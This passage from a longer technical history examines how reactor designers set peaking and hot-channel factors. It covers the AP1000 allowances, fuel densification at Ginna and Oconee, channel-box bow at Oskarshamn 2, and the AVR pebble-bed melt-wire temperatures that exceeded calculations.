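The mixing coefficient describes how much water neighbouring channels exchange. It is the sideways flow between two channels divided by the product of the water's density, its upward speed and the area of the opening between them. Mixing cools the hot channel, so a low coefficient makes the channel hotter in the calculation. Westinghouse derived 0.038 from tests of an earlier design with grids 26 inches apart. Tests of a later design with the same grid spacing gave 0.059. Extra mixing grids in the upper part of the AP1000's fuel reduce the spacing there to about 10 inches, which should raise the coefficient further. Westinghouse nevertheless kept 0.038, which is 36 percent below the later test result.

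The 5 percent reduction in flow has little effect on DNBR. Studies with an earlier code, THINC-IV, showed that even much more uneven flow at the inlet would have only a very small effect. PWR assemblies have no cans around them, so water from neighbouring assemblies soon makes up for a shortage at the bottom.

Westinghouse does not combine these pessimistic choices with the statistical limit. The choices raise the true probability of avoiding DNB above 95 percent by an amount the method does not calculate. This is safe, but it makes the AP1000's real margin hard to compare with that of a plant whose analysts made different choices.

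A pellet with slightly too much uranium produces a short spike in heat flux. The 1.03 in F_Q accounts for this spike when checking for melting, but Westinghouse applies no corresponding penalty for DNB, citing 1970s tests on heated rod bundles as evidence that short, fairly weak spikes do not need one. At Worcester, the comparable argument about clumps in fuel plates rested only on a calculation of sideways heat flow.

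### A thousand flux maps

The allowances of 5 percent on F_Q and 4 percent on F_ΔH come from comparisons with measurements. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* refers to about 1,000 flux maps from conditions very similar to those expected in the AP1000. These maps have limited resolution, since a detector sits in a tube inside an assembly and cannot measure the power of the individual rods around it. Converting its signal into the power of the hottest rod takes a calculation, and Westinghouse considers four sources of error:

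- The same neutron flux may not always produce the same signal.
- The calculated relation between the signal and the power of nearby rods may be wrong.
- A fixed detector loses sensitivity as neutrons use up its active material, and the correction for this may be inexact.
- Most assemblies contain no detector, and analysts have to infer their power from detectors some distance away.

Westinghouse used critical experiments to estimate the errors in relating a signal to nearby rods and in inferring power at a distance. In these experiments, a small array of fuel rods sustains a chain reaction at almost zero power, so experimenters can measure individual rods. The arrays included imitation guide tubes, control rods and absorbers. Westinghouse also took measurements in two of its operating plants, where a small detector travels through the core. It concluded that the error in the peak linear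 heat rate is less than 5 percent at a 95 percent confidence level, with only 5 percent of measurements exceeding the inferred value. The same kind of analysis gave 4 percent for the total power of the hottest rod. The smaller figure is plausible because errors at different heights partly cancel in a total.

Hundreds of later measurements at reactors around the world supported the 5 percent figure. Comparing calculated and measured power includes errors in both, so it tends to overstate the error of the calculation alone. The evidence is weaker for individual rods. Flux maps from operating reactors provide a thorough test of calculated power for whole assemblies, but estimating the power of an assembly's hottest rod from the assembly's power relies largely on critical experiments in small, cold arrays and on calculations checked against them.

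The AP1000 has fixed detectors in 42 of its 157 assemblies. After each refuelling, at least 30 must work until engineers have calibrated the model of the new core. After that, 21 are enough, with at least two in each quarter of the core. The system can then report the complete three-dimensional power distribution from measurements in about one assembly in seven. This works only if the model correctly predicts the pattern of power between the detectors, so more detectors are required before calibration.

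### Keeping within the limits

Older Westinghouse plants map their cores about once a month. The AP1000's online monitoring system combines the detector signals with calculated constants and can update the power distribution more than once a minute. It is accurate enough to check the limits above about 20 percent of rated power. The control room display compares the measured factors with the predicted ones, and an alarm warns of an actual or approaching violation.

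EDF Energy's safety documents for the UK EPR, a larger PWR, require physics tests at the start of every cycle, regular flux maps, and monitoring of the critical boron concentration, which is the concentration of boron in the water that exactly balances the chain reaction. If the measured concentration differs from the prediction, the core as a whole differs from the model, but the two can agree even when one assembly is too hot.

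The peak linear heat rate is proportional to both F_Q and the reactor's power, so operators can compensate for an excessive F_Q by reducing power. If F_Q is 2.70 at full power, it exceeds the limit by about 4 percent, and reducing power to 96 percent brings the peak linear heat rate back within its limit. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, operators have 15 minutes to reduce power by at least 1 percent for each 1 percent of excess, and 72 hours to lower the automatic shutdown settings in proportion. They must measure F_Q again before raising the power.

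If F_ΔH is too high, operators have four hours to correct it or reduce power below 50 percent. They must then repeat the measurement before the reactor passes 50 percent and 75 percent power, and again within a day of reaching 95 percent. The new measurements are necessary because the power shape changes with the power level, and a proportional reduction may not have the calculated effect.

Westinghouse deliberately includes no design margin for some departures, such as the rise in hot-channel factors when one quarter of the core unexpectedly starts to produce more power than the others. The plant relies instead on an alarm that compares the quarters. Engineers set the alarm to zero after reviewing a flux map and accepting any existing asymmetry, so it responds only to changes. At Fermi 1, an unexplained difference in sodium temperature between assemblies persisted for months, and no comparable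 rule forced the operators to resolve it.

A blocked inlet like Fermi 1's would also have milder effects in a PWR, because water can flow in from neighboring assemblies, whereas sodium in a canned assembly cannot get around a blockage at the bottom. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* cites tests of a similar fuel assembly with a completely blocked inlet nozzle, in which the flow recovered fully about 30 inches downstream. By Westinghouse's analysis, the rods would stay within the DNBR limit at full power. The plant also has sensors to detect loose metal parts weighing between 0.25 and 30 pounds.

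### Gaps in the monthly check

A monthly flux map records the power distribution while the reactor is running steadily. The F_Q limit must also hold during permitted manoeuvres, when xenon may shift power towards the top or bottom of the core. Many Westinghouse plants therefore multiply the measured F_Q at each height by a factor, W(z), calculated in advance for the worst permitted manoeuvre. The resulting transient F_Q must also stay within the limit.

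Westinghouse warned its customers about two flaws in this procedure. When the transient F_Q exceeded its limit, operators had to narrow the permitted difference between the power in the top and bottom halves of the core by 1 percent for every 1 percent of excess. In a 2009 notice, NSAL-09-5, Westinghouse reported that this might not lower the peak enough. The proportional rule works for reactor power because the peak scales with it, but F_Q has no such simple relation to the permitted range of top-to-bottom differences.

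NSAL-15-1, from 2015, concerned the interval between maps. Operators added a penalty if the steady F_Q had been growing, in case it crossed the limit before the next map. But the transient F_Q can grow while the steady one shrinks, because the two may peak at different heights. The procedure then required no penalty, even though the transient F_Q was closer to the limit and growing.

Westinghouse then rewrote the surveillance method. The NRC approved the new version, and plants have adopted it through licence amendments. Analysts now calculate several narrower operating ranges in advance, each with its own transient factors. If the transient F_Q is too high, operators move to a range already shown to be adequate or reduce power. The AP1000 depends less on these factors because its online system evaluates the current state of the core. If that system is out of service, operators use precalculated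 limits.

### Sampling all the uncertainties at once

Pipe-break calculations have changed in a similar way to the DNBR limits. The original U.S. rules prescribed unfavourable assumptions for almost every step. Since 1988, the NRC has also accepted realistic models, as long as the analyst quantifies the uncertainty and shows with high probability that the fuel stays within its limits. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

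In one common version, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a random value for every input, and simulates the whole accident. This requires no sensitivities or root-sum-square rule. If the analyst does this 59 times, the chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The highest result is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with more than 95 percent confidence, which makes it a 95/95 bound.

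The number 59 does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or how they interact. The method can therefore handle inputs that act together, like the linked pump and heat exchanger errors that Clinch River's engineers had to simulate separately. But the highest of 59 results can vary a lot from one set of runs to the next, and a high value reduces the plant's permitted power. An analyst can reduce this variation with more simulations, for example by taking the second highest of 93 results, which is also a 95/95 bound.

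These simulations still need peaking factors as inputs, since the cladding temperature depends on how much heat the hottest rod holds when the pipe breaks. The 95 percent covers the simulation's inputs and models but not errors in carrying out the analysis. Westinghouse had to issue a revised *AP1000 Core Reference Report* in 2014 after discovering an error in the calculation for small pipe breaks that was large enough to affect the conclusions.

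## Fuel that changed shape in service: Ginna and Oskarshamn

Months of irradiation shrink fuel pellets, stretch metal and bend rods, but the AP1000's manufacturing allowances assume that fuel leaves the factory slightly different from its drawing and then changes little. In 1972, engineers at the Ginna plant in New York State found that pellets had shrunk and left gaps in the fuel. In 1988, engineers at Oskarshamn 2 in Sweden found four failed rods next to assemblies whose metal boxes had bent. Both reactors were shut down for refuelling at the time, and their cores had already run in that condition.

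### Gaps in the fuel column

Ginna is a Westinghouse PWR that began commercial service in 1970. According to papers indexed by the NRC, the owner found the damaged fuel during refuelling in May 1972. It did not have enough new assemblies to replace all the affected ones and proposed to keep some of the affected ones in use. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated U.S. reactors before the NRC, held up the restart until it had reviewed the peaking factors and the accident analysis. On 23 June it let the plant run under interim conditions.

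The pellets had become denser, so each column had become shorter. Where a pellet stuck to the cladding, the pellets below it settled and left a gap in the column. The water pressure outside then slowly flattened the unsupported cladding into some of these gaps. Plants other than Ginna had gaps too. Chubb, Hott and colleagues (1975), in *The Influence of Fuel Microstructure on In-Pile Densification*, write that engineers had confirmed early in 1972 that densification caused the gaps in several PWRs.

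Manufacturers make uranium dioxide pellets by pressing powder and heating it until the grains fuse, which leaves a few percent of the volume as pores. Engineers already knew that temperatures of about 2,400 to 2,700 °F could close the pores in poorly fused pellets, but most of the fuel that shrank had been at only 700 to 1,900 °F. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Supplement No. 3 to the Safety Evaluation* of the Oconee 1 reactor, whose technical appendix dates from July 1973, attributes the shrinkage to fission. Fission knocks atoms out of place and leaves vacancies in the crystal, which migrate to grain boundaries and free surfaces until the pores disappear. Samples irradiated for less than 14 hours showed none of this shrinkage, and after about 2,000 hours it was probably complete. A core could therefore develop gaps within three months and keep operating with them until someone inspected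 the fuel.

Densification has three effects on a rod. The same power comes from a shorter column, so the linear heat rate rises. The pellets also shrink in diameter, which widens the space between pellet and cladding, so heat crosses it less easily and the pellets run hotter. The third effect is a local spike in power at each gap in the column. Uranium absorbs slow neutrons, so more of them remain where uranium is missing, and the pellets beside the gap and in the neighbouring rods undergo more fission. A gap in one rod can therefore cause a hot spot in a neighbouring rod that has no gap.

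Detectors had picked up these spikes before anyone opened the fuel. In *General Comments on the Ginna Fuel Problem* (1972), Morris Rosen, a technical assistant at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wrote that many operating reactors had recorded spikes in neutron flux and that these had been "until recently, ignored". He called the accepted fuel model "significantly different from reality" and suggested limiting reactor power until engineers had more operating experience. His superior, Angelo Giambusso, replied five days later in another AEC note of the same title. Giambusso disputed the word "ignored" because the staff had considered what the spikes meant, but he conceded that it was fair to ask whether it had evaluated them adequately. He also thought it premature to call the model unrealistic before anyone had redone the calculations. Neither objected to letting Ginna and two similar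 plants, Robinson and Point Beach, run under restrictions.

Part of the case for restarting Ginna was a new calculation of the worst pipe break. The staff limited the cladding temperature of the degraded fuel to 1,800 °F and calculated the highest linear heat rate that would keep the cladding within that limit. The AEC's limit for Oconee's undamaged fuel was 2,300 °F. Rosen pointed out that this approach trades margin in temperature for margin in the peaking factor, and assumes that weakened cladding will behave acceptably as long as its calculated temperature is low enough. Nobody had tested that assumption on fuel like Ginna's.

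### How S(z) was calculated

In November 1972 the AEC published a technical report on densification and asked applicants for reactor licences to redo their safety analyses with it. Its deliberately severe rules required analysts to assume that all the shrinkage happened at once, from a low starting density to 96.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. Analysts also had to assume that a pellet's length shrank by half the fractional loss of volume and its radius by a third. These two fractions cannot both be right, because a cylinder's fractional change in volume is its fractional change in length plus twice its fractional change in radius, and 1/2 + 2/3 is more than 1. The rules used both because they bounded each effect separately.

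A pellet that goes from 94 to 96.5 percent of theoretical density loses 2.6 percent of its volume. Under the AEC's rule, it loses 1.3 percent of its length, which shortens a 12-foot column of such pellets by almost 2 inches. At Oconee 1, a reactor in South Carolina built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the shorter column raised the average linear heat rate from 5.66 to 5.74 kW/ft, or 1.4 percent.

The spikes needed a factor of their own, the power spike factor S(z), where z is the height in the core. B&W's analysts calculated it in three steps:

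1. They calculated the spike that a gap of a given size causes in the fuel around it.
2. They combined this with the probability of gaps of each size, to find how likely spikes of each size were.
3. They combined those probabilities with the planned distribution of power among the rods, because a spike matters most in a rod that is already near the peak.

The third step addresses Judge and Bohl's general point about hot channels, since a spike is more likely to land on a limiting rod when there are many limiting rods. B&W took most of the model and its data from Westinghouse but used the gap probabilities that the AEC recommended.

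S(z) rose almost linearly with height from its starting value to a maximum of 1.13 at the top of the core, probably because a gap can be no longer than the total shrinkage of the pellets below it. With 1.4 percent shrinkage, the longest possible gap is about 1 inch halfway up a 12-foot column and 2 inches at the top.

The factor enters F_Q inside the search for the worst height:

F_Q = [maximum over z of F_XY(z) × P(z) × S(z)] × F_U × F_E

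P(z) is the power of the slice at height z divided by that of the average slice, and the other terms are those of the AP1000 formula. The loss depends on where the power peaks. If S(z) rises linearly from 1 to 1.13 and the power follows a cosine that peaks at mid-height, the highest product is 6.6 percent larger than without the spikes. If the power peaks nine tenths of the way up, the increase is about 12 percent.

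The 1.05 and 1.03 allowances in today's AP1000 formula, neither of which accounts for gaps, would cover only the smaller of these two increases, and only if they weren't needed for anything else.

### What the new factor cost at Oconee

B&W's analysts calculated the effect on DNB using a power shape that peaked near the top of the core, where S(z) was largest. That shape gave the largest penalty, although the reactor could not produce it. The DNBR at the highest power the protection system allowed fell 4.46 percent, from 1.55 to about 1.48. The owner restored it to 1.55 by lowering that power limit from 114 to 112 percent. A small cut in power raises DNBR by a larger percentage because it lowers the heat flux and also keeps the water cooler, which raises the critical heat flux.

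The limits on linear heat rate fell further. The heat rate at which the centre of a pellet would melt dropped from 22.2 to 20.1 kW/ft. Much of this drop came from a dispute over TAFY, the B&W code that calculated pellet temperatures. TAFY assumed that at least 10 percent of a pellet's circumference always touched the cladding. The formula for this contact came from experiments on rods with gaps of at most 0.0066 inch, and TAFY overpredicted all 82 temperatures measured in them, by 21 percent on average. For another 18 measurements, on rods with a gap of 0.0245 inch, its predictions were close but often too low. The gap in Oconee's densified fuel was about 0.013 inch, between the two.

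B&W pooled the two sets of data and reported that TAFY overpredicted temperatures by 18 percent on average. The Atomic Energy Commission staff rejected this because the larger set hid the weakness in the smaller one. They required B&W to reduce the calculated heat transfer across the gap by 25 percent and to omit a favourable change in the structure of hot fuel that had been included in TAFY. With these corrections and the fuel's actual dimensions, the peak temperature TAFY calculated at 16 kW/ft rose from 4,000 to 4,320 °F, much closer to the staff's own figure of 4,466 °F.

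The tightest limit came from the analysis of a pipe break. B&W first calculated a limit of 19.8 kW/ft, and the corrected value was 18.65 kW/ft. The staff then divided by 1.11 to allow for one quarter of the core producing more power than the others, which gave 16.80 kW/ft, or 2.93 times the average. Operators stayed within this limit by keeping the control rods in a narrower range of positions.

### Returning the factor to 1

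Other measures dealt with the gaps themselves. B&W had planned to pressurize only some of its fuel rods with helium, but it pressurized all of them because internal pressure helps the cladding resist collapse. The AEC staff knew of no pressurized rod that had collapsed. They still limited Oconee's first fuel load to 7,500 hours at full power because they did not accept B&W's method for predicting collapse beyond that.

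Manufacturers meanwhile learned to make pellets that hardly shrink. *A review of irradiation-induced densification in uranium dioxide fuel*, which covers research from 1972 to 1975, concludes that manufacturers can routinely produce stable fuel by controlling the process. A factory can check a batch by reheating sample pellets and measuring whether they get denser. Global Nuclear Fuel's *Densification Testing* describes densification as a routine consideration in fuel design since 1972.

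The evidence for such a test had been weaker at first. In 1973 B&W reheated pellets and found that they shrank more evenly in all directions than the AEC's rules assumed. The staff noted that these pellets had shrunk without irradiation or the weight of other pellets pressing down, so the result did not settle how pellets shrink in a reactor. Later work had to establish how shrinkage from reheating relates to shrinkage in a reactor.

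Westinghouse eventually argued for dropping S(z) in a report that the NRC lists under a title referring to "Densification Power Spike Factor Elimination". The *AP1000 Design Control Document* now uses a value of 1.0, on the grounds that modern manufacturing has essentially eliminated the effect. Analysts at Oak Ridge's research reactor also set a factor to 1.0, but they did so because they had too few experiments to estimate it. The AP1000's value depends on factories continuing to make stable pellets, and it would be wrong if a change in the process brought the gaps back.

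### The bent boxes at Oskarshamn 2

In a boiling water reactor (BWR), water boils as it rises through the core. Each assembly stands inside a square metal tube called a channel box, and control rods move in the water-filled spaces between the boxes. A film of liquid water cools the upper part of the fuel rods. If the film boils away, a condition called dryout, the cladding overheats. Operators guard against dryout using the critical power ratio (CPR), which is the power at which dryout would begin in an assembly divided by the assembly's actual power. The lowest CPR in the core, called the minimum critical power ratio (MCPR), must stay above a safety limit slightly greater than 1.

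NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-69* (1989) describes four failed fuel rods found in four separate assemblies at an unnamed foreign BWR in August 1988. The plant's name, Oskarshamn 2, appears on slides for an NRC committee meeting in February 1990. The slides are in the same file as NUBARG's *Comments On Draft NRC Bulletin On Loss Of Fill-Oil In Rosemount Transmitters* (1990), an industry group's letter on another subject.

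Each of the four failed rods was the corner rod next to a control rod. Each was heavily oxidized and had a hole just below the top spacer grid. Their positions in the core were symmetrical, which suggested a common cause rather than chance defects. Investigators examined the rods in shielded laboratories and concluded that they had been in dryout for two to seven days of steady operation.

The failed rods stood beside older assemblies whose channel boxes were in use for the second time. Neutrons make the zirconium alloy in a box grow longer, and if one side receives more neutrons than the opposite side, that side grows more and the box bows. According to NRC's *Bulletin 90-02* (1990), growth speeds up at a burnup of about 50 to 60 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. A box may reach that level only if the plant moves it to a new bundle when the old one is spent.

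The bow widened the water gap next to the failed rods. The extra water slowed more neutrons, which raised the power of the nearest rods, as water did at the edges of the APPR-1's fuel plates. At Oskarshamn 2, fresh fuel stood beside the widened gap, which raised the peak further. The plant's process computer calculated MCPR as though the gap had its normal width, and it also modelled a new type of fuel assembly, SVEA-64, incorrectly.

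The bow alone contributed an error of about 15 percent in the calculated MCPR. If the calculated value is 15 percent too high, a calculated MCPR of 1.15 corresponds to a true value of 1.0, and dryout is about to begin. The operators followed their procedures and kept the calculated ratio within its limit, but in four places the true ratio was low enough for rods to lose their water film.

Other instruments would probably not have revealed the bowing. BWR operators check the power distribution with probes that travel through the core. According to the NRC's slides, bowing has a negligible effect on probes that measure gamma rays. It does affect probes that measure slow neutrons, but the effect fell within the existing allowance for their uncertainty, so it would have been hard to recognize as a fault.

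### Bulletin 90-02

The fuel's manufacturer, ABB Atom, told the NRC about the failures in July 1989. The information notice followed in September and required no action from plant owners. The NRC staff then drafted a stronger letter to the owners of all U.S. boiling water reactors. It would have required them either to adopt an approved method that accounted for bow or to reduce their CPR margin by a fixed amount. Owners who chose the fixed reduction would also have had to remove every reused box. The review committee narrowed the request to plants that were reusing boxes.

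The result was NRC Bulletin 90-02, issued in March 1990. Owners who reused boxes had to verify that they met their CPR limits. Within 30 days they also had to report, under oath, how many reused boxes they had, where the boxes were, and what method and data they used to account for bow. All other owners had to include bow in the analysis for their next reload.

| Use of the channel box | Largest expected loss of CPR |
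|---|---|
| One bundle lifetime, D-lattice plants | 0.04 |
| One bundle lifetime, C- and S-lattice plants | 0.02 |
| Second bundle lifetime | up to 0.20 |

(The lattice letters refer to the arrangement of the water gaps. In a D-lattice the gaps on the control rod side are wider than the others.)

An owner could subtract the first or second value from the calculated margin instead of modelling bow in detail. These values covered the largest bow expected in a box used once, but the bulletin gave no equivalent allowance for reused boxes, and the two American fuel suppliers, General Electric and Advanced Nuclear Fuels, had made no recommendations for them. The 0.20 describes how large the loss might be, and a plant that subtracted it would have given up much of its permitted power.

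Reuse was common at some plants. In the Monticello reactor in Minnesota, 217 of the 484 assemblies had boxes in their second lifetime, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. Another owner told the NRC that it would replace each box at about 35 to 40 gigawatt-days per short ton (39 to 44 per tonne), safely below the point where the growth accelerated.

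### Rods that bow in pressurized water reactors

PWR assemblies have no channel boxes, but their fuel rods can bow between the support grids. A rod that bows away from its neighbours leaves extra water beside them, which raises the local power, while one that bows towards a neighbour narrows the coolant channel and can reduce the margin to DNB. Engineers measured how far the coolant channels had closed in used assemblies, so in this case they could calculate a penalty from inspection records without waiting for rods to fail.

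In 1973 Westinghouse gave the NRC's predecessor the results of tests on how rod bowing affects DNB. The tests used a bundle of 16 electrically heated rods, some of them bowed until they touched. According to NRC's *Interim Safety Evaluation Report on Effects of Fuel Rod Bowing*, later data led the staff to reconsider the methods they had used until then.

The AP1000's rod-bow factor of 1.056 on F_Q, combined statistically with the other allowances, gives a total slightly below the product of 1.05 and 1.03 in the F_Q formula. Westinghouse calculates the DNBR penalty, less than about 2 percent, at an average assembly burnup of 24,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Rods continue to bow beyond that burnup, but they produce less power as their fissile material runs out, so Westinghouse applies no further penalty.

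The *AP1000 Design Control Document* allows a plant to offset the DNBR penalty for rod bow with the DNBR margin that Westinghouse reserves for such penalties, with conservatism left in the DNBR calculation, or with a measured F_ΔH that is lower, or a measured coolant flow that is higher, than the safety analysis assumes.

Whole assemblies also bow, which makes the water gaps between them uneven and can move the hot spots. According to the American Nuclear Society, the German company TÜV Nord EnSys is developing a method to include this effect in core analysis. Its engineers vary the gaps between different types of fuel in a full-core model, then derive functions that calculate the largest local rise in power from the properties of the fuel beside the gap.

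### What the unused margin did in the meantime

Each new factor entered practice in much the same way. Inspection or a failure revealed a change that the models did not include, regulators restricted operation using a rough bound, and analysts replaced the bound with a calculated factor. Manufacturers could then remove the cause, as they did with densification, or owners could retire the part earlier, as they did with channel boxes. Fuel rods still bow in service, so analysts still apply a rod bow factor.

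Before the discovery, the only protection was margin set aside for other purposes. At Oconee, densification reduced the DNBR from 1.55 to 1.48 against a limit of 1.3, using up about a quarter of the margin. This suggests that a similar reactor running with undiscovered gaps would have kept most of its margin to DNB.

The margin in a pipe break may have been much thinner. At a hearing on emergency cooling in June 1972, a witness agreed that the effects related to pellet movement would add up to more than 600 degrees. Rosen quoted the exchange to indicate the size of the problem. No pipe broke at Ginna, so the plant's safe operation with gaps in its fuel is not evidence that the cladding would have survived a pipe break.

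A BWR's operating limit on MCPR is higher than its safety limit, to leave margin for a sudden disturbance such as a loss of the turbine. At Oskarshamn 2, bow and the modelling error used up that margin during steady operation, so a further disturbance would have started with the core already beyond its safety limit.

The NRC staff again relied on unused margin when they argued that U.S. plants could keep running until they corrected their calculations. Their slides cite conservatism in the safety limit, the low probability of a severe disturbance in the meantime, and the argument that a rod beyond the limit would probably not enter dryout or would not stay there for long. The last argument does not fit Oskarshamn 2, where rods stayed in dryout for days. It is more reasonable for boxes in their first lifetime, whose expected loss was at most a fifth of the worst case.

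Advanced Nuclear Fuels went further and argued that its approved methods were already conservative enough to cover bow. Even if they were, the same conservatism could not also cover what it was originally meant for. The NRC still expected owners who used each channel box only once to account for bow explicitly at their next reload.

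## The AVR pebble-bed reactor: measured temperatures above the calculated peak

After the failures at Ginna and Oskarshamn, engineers examined the fuel and traced the errors to gaps and bent boxes. The core of the AVR, an experimental reactor at Jülich in West Germany, turned out to be far hotter than calculated, but specialists still disagreed about the reason decades later.

The AVR ran from 1967 to 1988 and produced 46 megawatts of heat. Its core was a loose heap of about 100,000 graphite spheres, each 6 cm across, in a cylinder 3 metres wide. A typical sphere contained 10,000 to 40,000 fuel particles with carbon coatings to hold in the fission products. Helium entered at the bottom at about 270 °C and rose through the gaps between the spheres to a steam generator above. Operators added spheres at the top, removed them at the bottom and sent most of them through again. Fresh spheres went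 into the outer zone and partly used ones into the centre, which flattened the power distribution.

According to Moormann (2008), a scientist at the Jülich research centre, in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation*, thermocouples cannot survive in a pebble bed because the moving spheres destroy them. The AVR had thermocouples in the graphite ceiling above the core, but the helium had already mixed by the time it reached them, and 30 percent of them failed during installation or operation, according to *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR* (Küppers, Hahn and colleagues, 2014), the report of an outside expert group. The operators mostly inferred the mean outlet temperature from the helium flow and the steam generator's power. In early 1976 they used a wrong relation between blower speed and temperature, and the mean reached 984 °C, above the 950 °C limit.

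### What a heap of spheres hides

In a fuel assembly, the drawing fixes the width of each coolant channel. In a heap, the channels are whatever gaps the spheres happen to leave. The share of the volume that is empty, the void fraction, averages about 0.40 in a random heap and can fall to 0.26 in the densest packing. For turbulent flow, the Ergun equation, a standard formula for packed beds, makes the pressure drop proportional to (1 − ε)u²/ε³, where ε is the void fraction and u the helium's speed averaged over the whole cross-section. All paths through the bed have the same pressure drop, so

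u ∝ √[ε³ / (1 − ε)]

A region with a void fraction of 0.36 instead of 0.40 gets 17 percent less helium and contains 7 percent more fuel, so the helium there heats up 29 percent more. At a mean outlet temperature of 950 °C, this adds nearly 200 °C if the dense region fills the full height of the bed and no helium mixes in from the sides. Mixing greatly reduces the effect in a small cluster. Moormann expects several hundred degrees of extra heating in a dense region of some thousand spheres.

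Helium can also go around the bed, through borings for the control rods or gaps in the surrounding structure. If a fraction b of it does so and stays cold, the rest has to carry all the heat:

rise through the bed = mean rise / (1 − b)

The energy balance gives only the mean gas temperature after the bed and bypass streams have mixed. With a mean rise of 684 °C, a 6 percent bypass makes the bed outlet 44 °C hotter without changing the calculated mean.

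The power was uneven too. The AVR's four control rods moved inside graphite columns, called noses, projecting into the core. Graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many, so the fuel beside a nose's tip produced extra power. The fuel's position was uncertain because nobody could watch the spheres move. Even at the end of the AVR's life, the observed times that spheres spent in the inner core differed from the calculated ones by up to about 30 percent.

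The calculated peak depended heavily on how much of this geometry a computer code could represent. Küppers and colleagues compare three generations of code for the same reactor conditions:

| Code | Introduced | Hottest gas at a mean outlet of 850 °C | Scaled to a mean of 950 °C | Highest rise ÷ mean rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVR-70 | 1969 | 893 °C | 1,000 °C | 1.07 |
| AVR-80 | 1981 | 934 °C | 1,048 °C | 1.14 |
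| AVR-3D | 1984 | 1,014 °C | 1,142 °C | 1.28 |

The scaling assumes that every temperature rise grows in proportion to the mean rise. The expert group found this assumption accurate to about 2 °C in one test. AVR-70 and AVR-80 were two-dimensional and had to simplify the shape of the core, whereas AVR-3D could include the noses. Much of the 80 °C difference between AVR-80 and AVR-3D was probably error from details too small for AVR-80 to resolve, which became visible only with the finer model.

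### Twenty wires in each sphere

On 23 September 1986, with the mean outlet temperature at 950 °C, the operators put 190 unfuelled graphite spheres on top of the bed. Each contained 20 metal wires with melting points from 650 to 1,280 °C, sealed in quartz capsules. The operators held the temperature steady until 28 October, by which time the spheres should have sunk about 70 cm and left the hottest zone. According to Moormann, calculations had predicted at most 1,123 °C for spheres in the outer zone and 1,051 °C for those in the inner zone.

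The spheres came out slowly, and by mid-1988 the researchers had evaluated 143 of them.

| Highest temperature of the sphere | Fed into inner zone | Fed into outer zone |
|---|---|---|
| 920–1,072 °C | 35% | 0% |
| 1,073–1,280 °C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280 °C (every wire melted) | 7% | 31% |

The number of spheres in the last group is uncertain. The researchers' 1990 evaluation lists 19 in a table and shows 21 in a graph, and four of the table's entries have question marks. Either number is about one sphere in seven. The true share may well be higher, because most of the missing spheres belonged to the outer zone, where melting was most common.

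Melt wires bracket a sphere's maximum temperature between the melting point of the highest-melting wire that melted and that of the next wire. When all 20 wires have melted, they give only a lower bound of 1,280 °C, which is 138 °C above the highest gas temperature that AVR-3D predicted. The wires would look the same whether the actual excess was 140 °C or 300 °C.

The wires also could not record when or exactly where a sphere reached its highest temperature, and they measured test spheres rather than fuel. Moormann estimates that the surfaces of fuel spheres were about 22 °C hotter than the test spheres, which puts the hottest ones more than 200 °C above the 1,070 °C calculated for the licence. The particles inside could be up to 120 °C hotter than the surface. Moormann roughly estimates that the peak surface temperature in the outer zone was 1,380 to 1,420 °C, but the wires cannot confirm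 this.

The researchers later compared the irradiated wires with fresh ones and found no significant change in their melting points. They could not repeat the test with wires that melt at higher temperatures, although suitable metals had been known since 1972. After the first results, the AVR lost its permission to run at 950 °C, and the operators reduced the mean outlet temperature to 810 °C. The reactor shut down permanently on 31 December 1988.

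The calculated peak had also supported another part of the safety case. If a steam generator tube breaks, steam reacts with hot graphite to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and the reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature. From 1974 the licence required a yearly demonstration that these gases would stay below 12 percent of the mixture with helium. Küppers and colleagues presume that these demonstrations used calculated fuel temperatures, and they found no new analysis done after the melt-wire results.

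### Earlier signs

The operators had already tested two smaller batches of spheres. In 1972, at a mean outlet temperature of 800 °C, the hottest of 25 evaluated spheres reached 968 °C, about 48 °C above the calculated maximum. This was well below the 1,070 °C limit, and a calculation that ignored the conical piles under the feed tubes gave 983 °C, so the result did not clearly contradict the models.

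In 1974 the operators raised the mean to 950 °C with a different mix of fuel and a different loading pattern, but they did not repeat the test for twelve years. In April 1978 they installed two rods with thermocouples in the ceiling, and these measured gas temperatures above the inner core about 100 °C higher than those from a later three-dimensional calculation. Küppers and colleagues write that they cannot understand why nobody sent new test spheres through the core in those years. Fission product release did not rise during the 1986 test, which suggests that the high temperatures had occurred before.

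### Bypass, packing or loading

Nobody in the later dispute denies the measurement. PBMR, a South African company developing a pebble-bed reactor, replied sharply to Moormann's report. In a 2009 article in Nuclear Engineering International, the company accepted that the gas had been much hotter than calculated and blamed the difference mainly on the neglect of bypass flow.

Its evidence came from a new simulation that coupled a neutron code to a fluid dynamics code. Viljoen, Sen and colleagues (2008), in *The Re-Evaluation of the AVR Melt-Wire Experiment Using Modern Methods*, identified bypass flow as potentially the largest contributor to the discrepancy and calculated bounds on its effect. According to Küppers and colleagues, the borings in the noses could carry 5 to 6 percent of the helium and raise the highest gas temperature by about 44 °C, which agrees with the simple formula. A 5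 mm gap outside the carbon bricks could add 92 °C, and easier flow along the wall another 15 °C. If the three effects add to AVR-3D's 1,142 °C, the total is 1,293 °C, which is just enough to melt the last wire but below Moormann's estimate for the outer zone.

Moormann objected that bypass outside the core should heat the whole bed evenly, which the measurements did not show. One AVR experiment supports an explanation that involves flow. When the operators stopped the forced flow and kept a little nuclear heating to simulate a loss of coolant, test spheres in the inner core did not exceed the calculated temperatures. An error in the calculated power alone should have appeared in that test too. But dense packing also affects temperature through the flow, so the experiment cannot distinguish it from bypass.

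Other faults were specific to the AVR. The central feed tube dropped spheres about half a metre to one side of the axis, which made the power lopsided. In 1988, temperatures in the noses differed by up to 200 °C around the core. The operators had also miscalculated the best ratio of fuel between the two zones, and their equipment measured the burnup of returning spheres poorly until 1981.

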